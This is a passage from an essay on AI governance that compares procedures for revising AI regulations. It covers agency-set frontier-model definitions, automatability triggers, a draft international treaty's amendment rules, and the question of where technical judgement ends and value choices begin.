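In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and spend almost without limit on being able to regulate it well later. The money would pay for staff, model evaluations and collecting information from companies. They argue that nobody can predict what advanced AI will do and that a competent regulator takes years to build. Both work at LawAI, which also published O'Keefe's proposal on government AI.

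They want regulators to have the power to amend the rules. They would have an agency, instead of a statute, define "frontier model", and they cite California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, as a warning. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after legislators passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. Changing the $100 million figure would have taken a new law.

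Winter and Bullock accept that agencies answer to voters less directly than legislatures do. They would limit what the agency may change and have elected politicians oversee it. They also decline to recommend broader emergency powers, because a government could use them against its opponents. This division of power is reasonable for definitions, but it doesn't settle who decides when stricter rules are needed. A government that never decided they were needed could postpone them indefinitely.

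LawAI (2026) describes one way to divide this power, an "automatability trigger". The legislature passes a safety law now, but the law takes effect only when an official finds that AI can check compliance cheaply and accurately. In the institute's example, a law restricting the export of certain risky models would take effect a month after the official found a tool that wrongly flags at most 1% of harmless models, misses at most 1% of risky ones and costs at most $10,000 per model.

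Legislators would therefore vote on the error rates, which scientific panels usually settle. Even a 1% rate has consequences they might not expect. Among 1,000 models of which 10 are risky, the tool would flag about 10 risky models and about 10 harmless ones, and the chance of missing at least one risky model would be nearly 10%. The proposal acknowledges that an official who disliked the law could delay it by never making the finding. A deadline would help, as would letting a scientific panel make the finding.

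### Advice from Europe's ethicists

On November 16, 2026, two groups that advise the European Commission, one of scientists and one of ethics specialists, issued a joint statement. According to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they want regulation to keep pace with the technology without compromising existing law. Low-risk uses could move faster, while uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse would need stronger testing and human oversight. The groups also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems without depending on the companies that build them.

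The recommendations concern the content of the rules more than who should change them. Having ethicists and scientists advise together makes it harder to pass off a value judgement as a finding. But David Estlund's objection to rule by the wise applies to ethicists too, since their training doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk other people should run. The advice not to compromise existing law would count against Proposal A, but elected politicians would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

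### A draft treaty with two speeds

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, sets out in detail who may amend the treaty. It accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The treaty would ban the development of superhuman AI and create an international agency with a director-general, a technical staff and a council of 15 countries. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would always have seats on the council but no vetoes.

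The draft has two procedures:

- **Technical changes.** The director-general proposes changes to thresholds, definitions and the boundaries of banned research, and a majority of the council approves them. If waiting would be a security risk, the director-general can change them at once for 30 days.
- **Amendments.** Changes to the purposes of the treaty's articles or to its voting procedures need the acceptance of every party. A proposal gets formal consideration only if a third of the parties support that.

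The 30-day power lets one official tighten a limit overnight but not keep it there. According to the notes to the draft, amendments are hard to pass so that pressure to relax thresholds can be resisted. But thresholds can be changed through the technical process, without an amendment. Ten council members make a quorum, so if only ten attended, six votes could raise the global limit on training compute, and the council could vote after 24 hours without consensus. The director-general would have to propose the increase, which is some protection, although the council appoints the director-general. Requiring a larger majority for increases than for reductions would fit the draft's aims better.

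A later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), shows why someone must be able to revise the rules quickly. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. But better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given ability about threefold a year. If that continued, a model trained with about 10^23 operations would match the banned ones within two years. The proposal therefore also restricts research on algorithms. Lifting the restrictions might require a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Experts could report on that record, but governments would have to decide how long it must be.

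### Proposals A and B under three designs

Three of the designs could suit a national or state AI law: a risk limit that legislators set and experts apply, as with the Dutch dikes; comply or explain, as with Britain's climate targets; and expert review followed by a vote, as with mitochondrial donation. The Montreal procedure would probably be the best model for an international cap, but only once countries had agreed to have one.

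| | Risk limit | Comply or explain | Review, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides in the end | A regulator, within the limit | A minister, with Parliament's approval | The legislature |
| Time in the real case | Not comparable | 8 weeks | Nearly 4 years |
| Proposal A: raise the threshold tenfold | Fails until the panel has enough clean tests | Passes if the minister insists | Comes too late to be useful |
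| Proposal B: double the cap | No agreed way to test it | Passes if the minister insists | Passes only after an open debate |
| Main danger | A regulator guesses at the risk | A weak excuse is enough | A needed reduction waits as long as an increase |

Proposal A suits the risk limit. If the law required the 59 clean tests, there would be no dispute over whether the panel's 20 were enough. If there are fewer than 59 models between the two thresholds, the panel could test all of them, but it would still have to judge the ones that companies build next. The panel would also need an accurate list of models. A panel relying on outsiders' old estimates of Anthropic's compute would have left most Claude models out of the sample. A risk limit therefore works only if developers have to report their compute and someone checks the reports.

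Proposal B has no equivalent of the 59 tests. METR could estimate the speed-up in Anthropic's research only very roughly, and no one knows how to convert a share of compute into a chance of catastrophe, so a regulator told to keep the risk below a limit would have to invent the conversion. Expert review and a vote fit better, because the legislature could weigh the uncertainty openly and the delay does little harm. In the earlier invented example, a six-month wait was enough to make developers prepare for the cap. Legislators wouldn't need four years, and a statutory deadline of about nine months would leave time for a panel's report and a citizens' assembly.

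A comply-or-explain procedure would be better for halving the cap, since a danger that justified the cut could be urgent. Within weeks of a panel advising a reduction, the minister would have to adopt it or publicly defend doing nothing. The same procedure is dangerous for an increase, because a minister could overrule the panel just as quickly.

### Where the technical part ends

All these designs depend on separating technical questions from questions of value, which critics doubt is possible. The physicist Alvin Weinberg described part of the difficulty in 1972, when he argued that science can't answer some questions that sound scientific. His example was whether a very low dose of radiation causes mutations. An experiment large enough to settle it directly would take about 8 billion mice, so regulators have to choose an assumption. How likely an AI system nobody has built is to cause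 a catastrophe is the same kind of question.

If a procedure depends on where the line between technical and moral questions falls, people will also fight over the line. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995) that American agencies present policy choices as science because courts and critics defer to science. Politicians do it too. In 2011 the US health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, stopped the Food and Drug Administration from letting girls of any age buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription, saying the manufacturer's data were insufficient. In 2013 a federal judge called the decision politically motivated and scientifically unjustified. A minister who wanted Proposal A would call it a technical update, opponents would call it a moral question, and each would be partly right.

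Many questions are clearly about either science or values, even if some mix the two. Chemists can judge whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work, but their expertise doesn't settle whether to accept a 1% chance of a thousand deaths. For mixed questions, lawmakers can choose the procedure by the form of the change, so that anyone can see which one applies. Under the Montreal Protocol, tightening the limit on a listed chemical is an adjustment, while adding a new chemical takes an amendment that countries must ratify. Both involve science and values, but the parties can act without first working out how much of each is involved.

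An AI law could let a regulator raise or lower a compute threshold by up to a factor of three and require a legislative vote for any larger change, including Proposal A. The limit would have to apply to the total change since the last vote. Otherwise, the regulator could multiply the threshold by 27 through three threefold increases without a vote.

A formal line still leaves important value choices on the technical side. Deciding not to count fine-tuning toward a threshold could exempt as many models as raising the threshold. Courts can catch some of these cases. In 2010 the Council of the EU used a power to settle non-essential details of border law to adopt rules on how guards may stop and board ships at sea. The European Parliament sued, and in 2012 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the rules because they involved political choices that belonged to the legislature. The case took more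 than two years, and the judges left the rules in force until they were replaced, so courts are poorly suited to stopping urgent mistakes.

Legislators could protect themselves sooner by letting a third of their members demand a vote on any change that the regulator calls technical. The regulator's supporters could still win the vote, but they would have to defend the change in public. A minority might demand a vote on every such change to slow the regulator down. The delay is tolerable when a change would loosen a rule, and a change that tightens one could take effect while the vote was pending.
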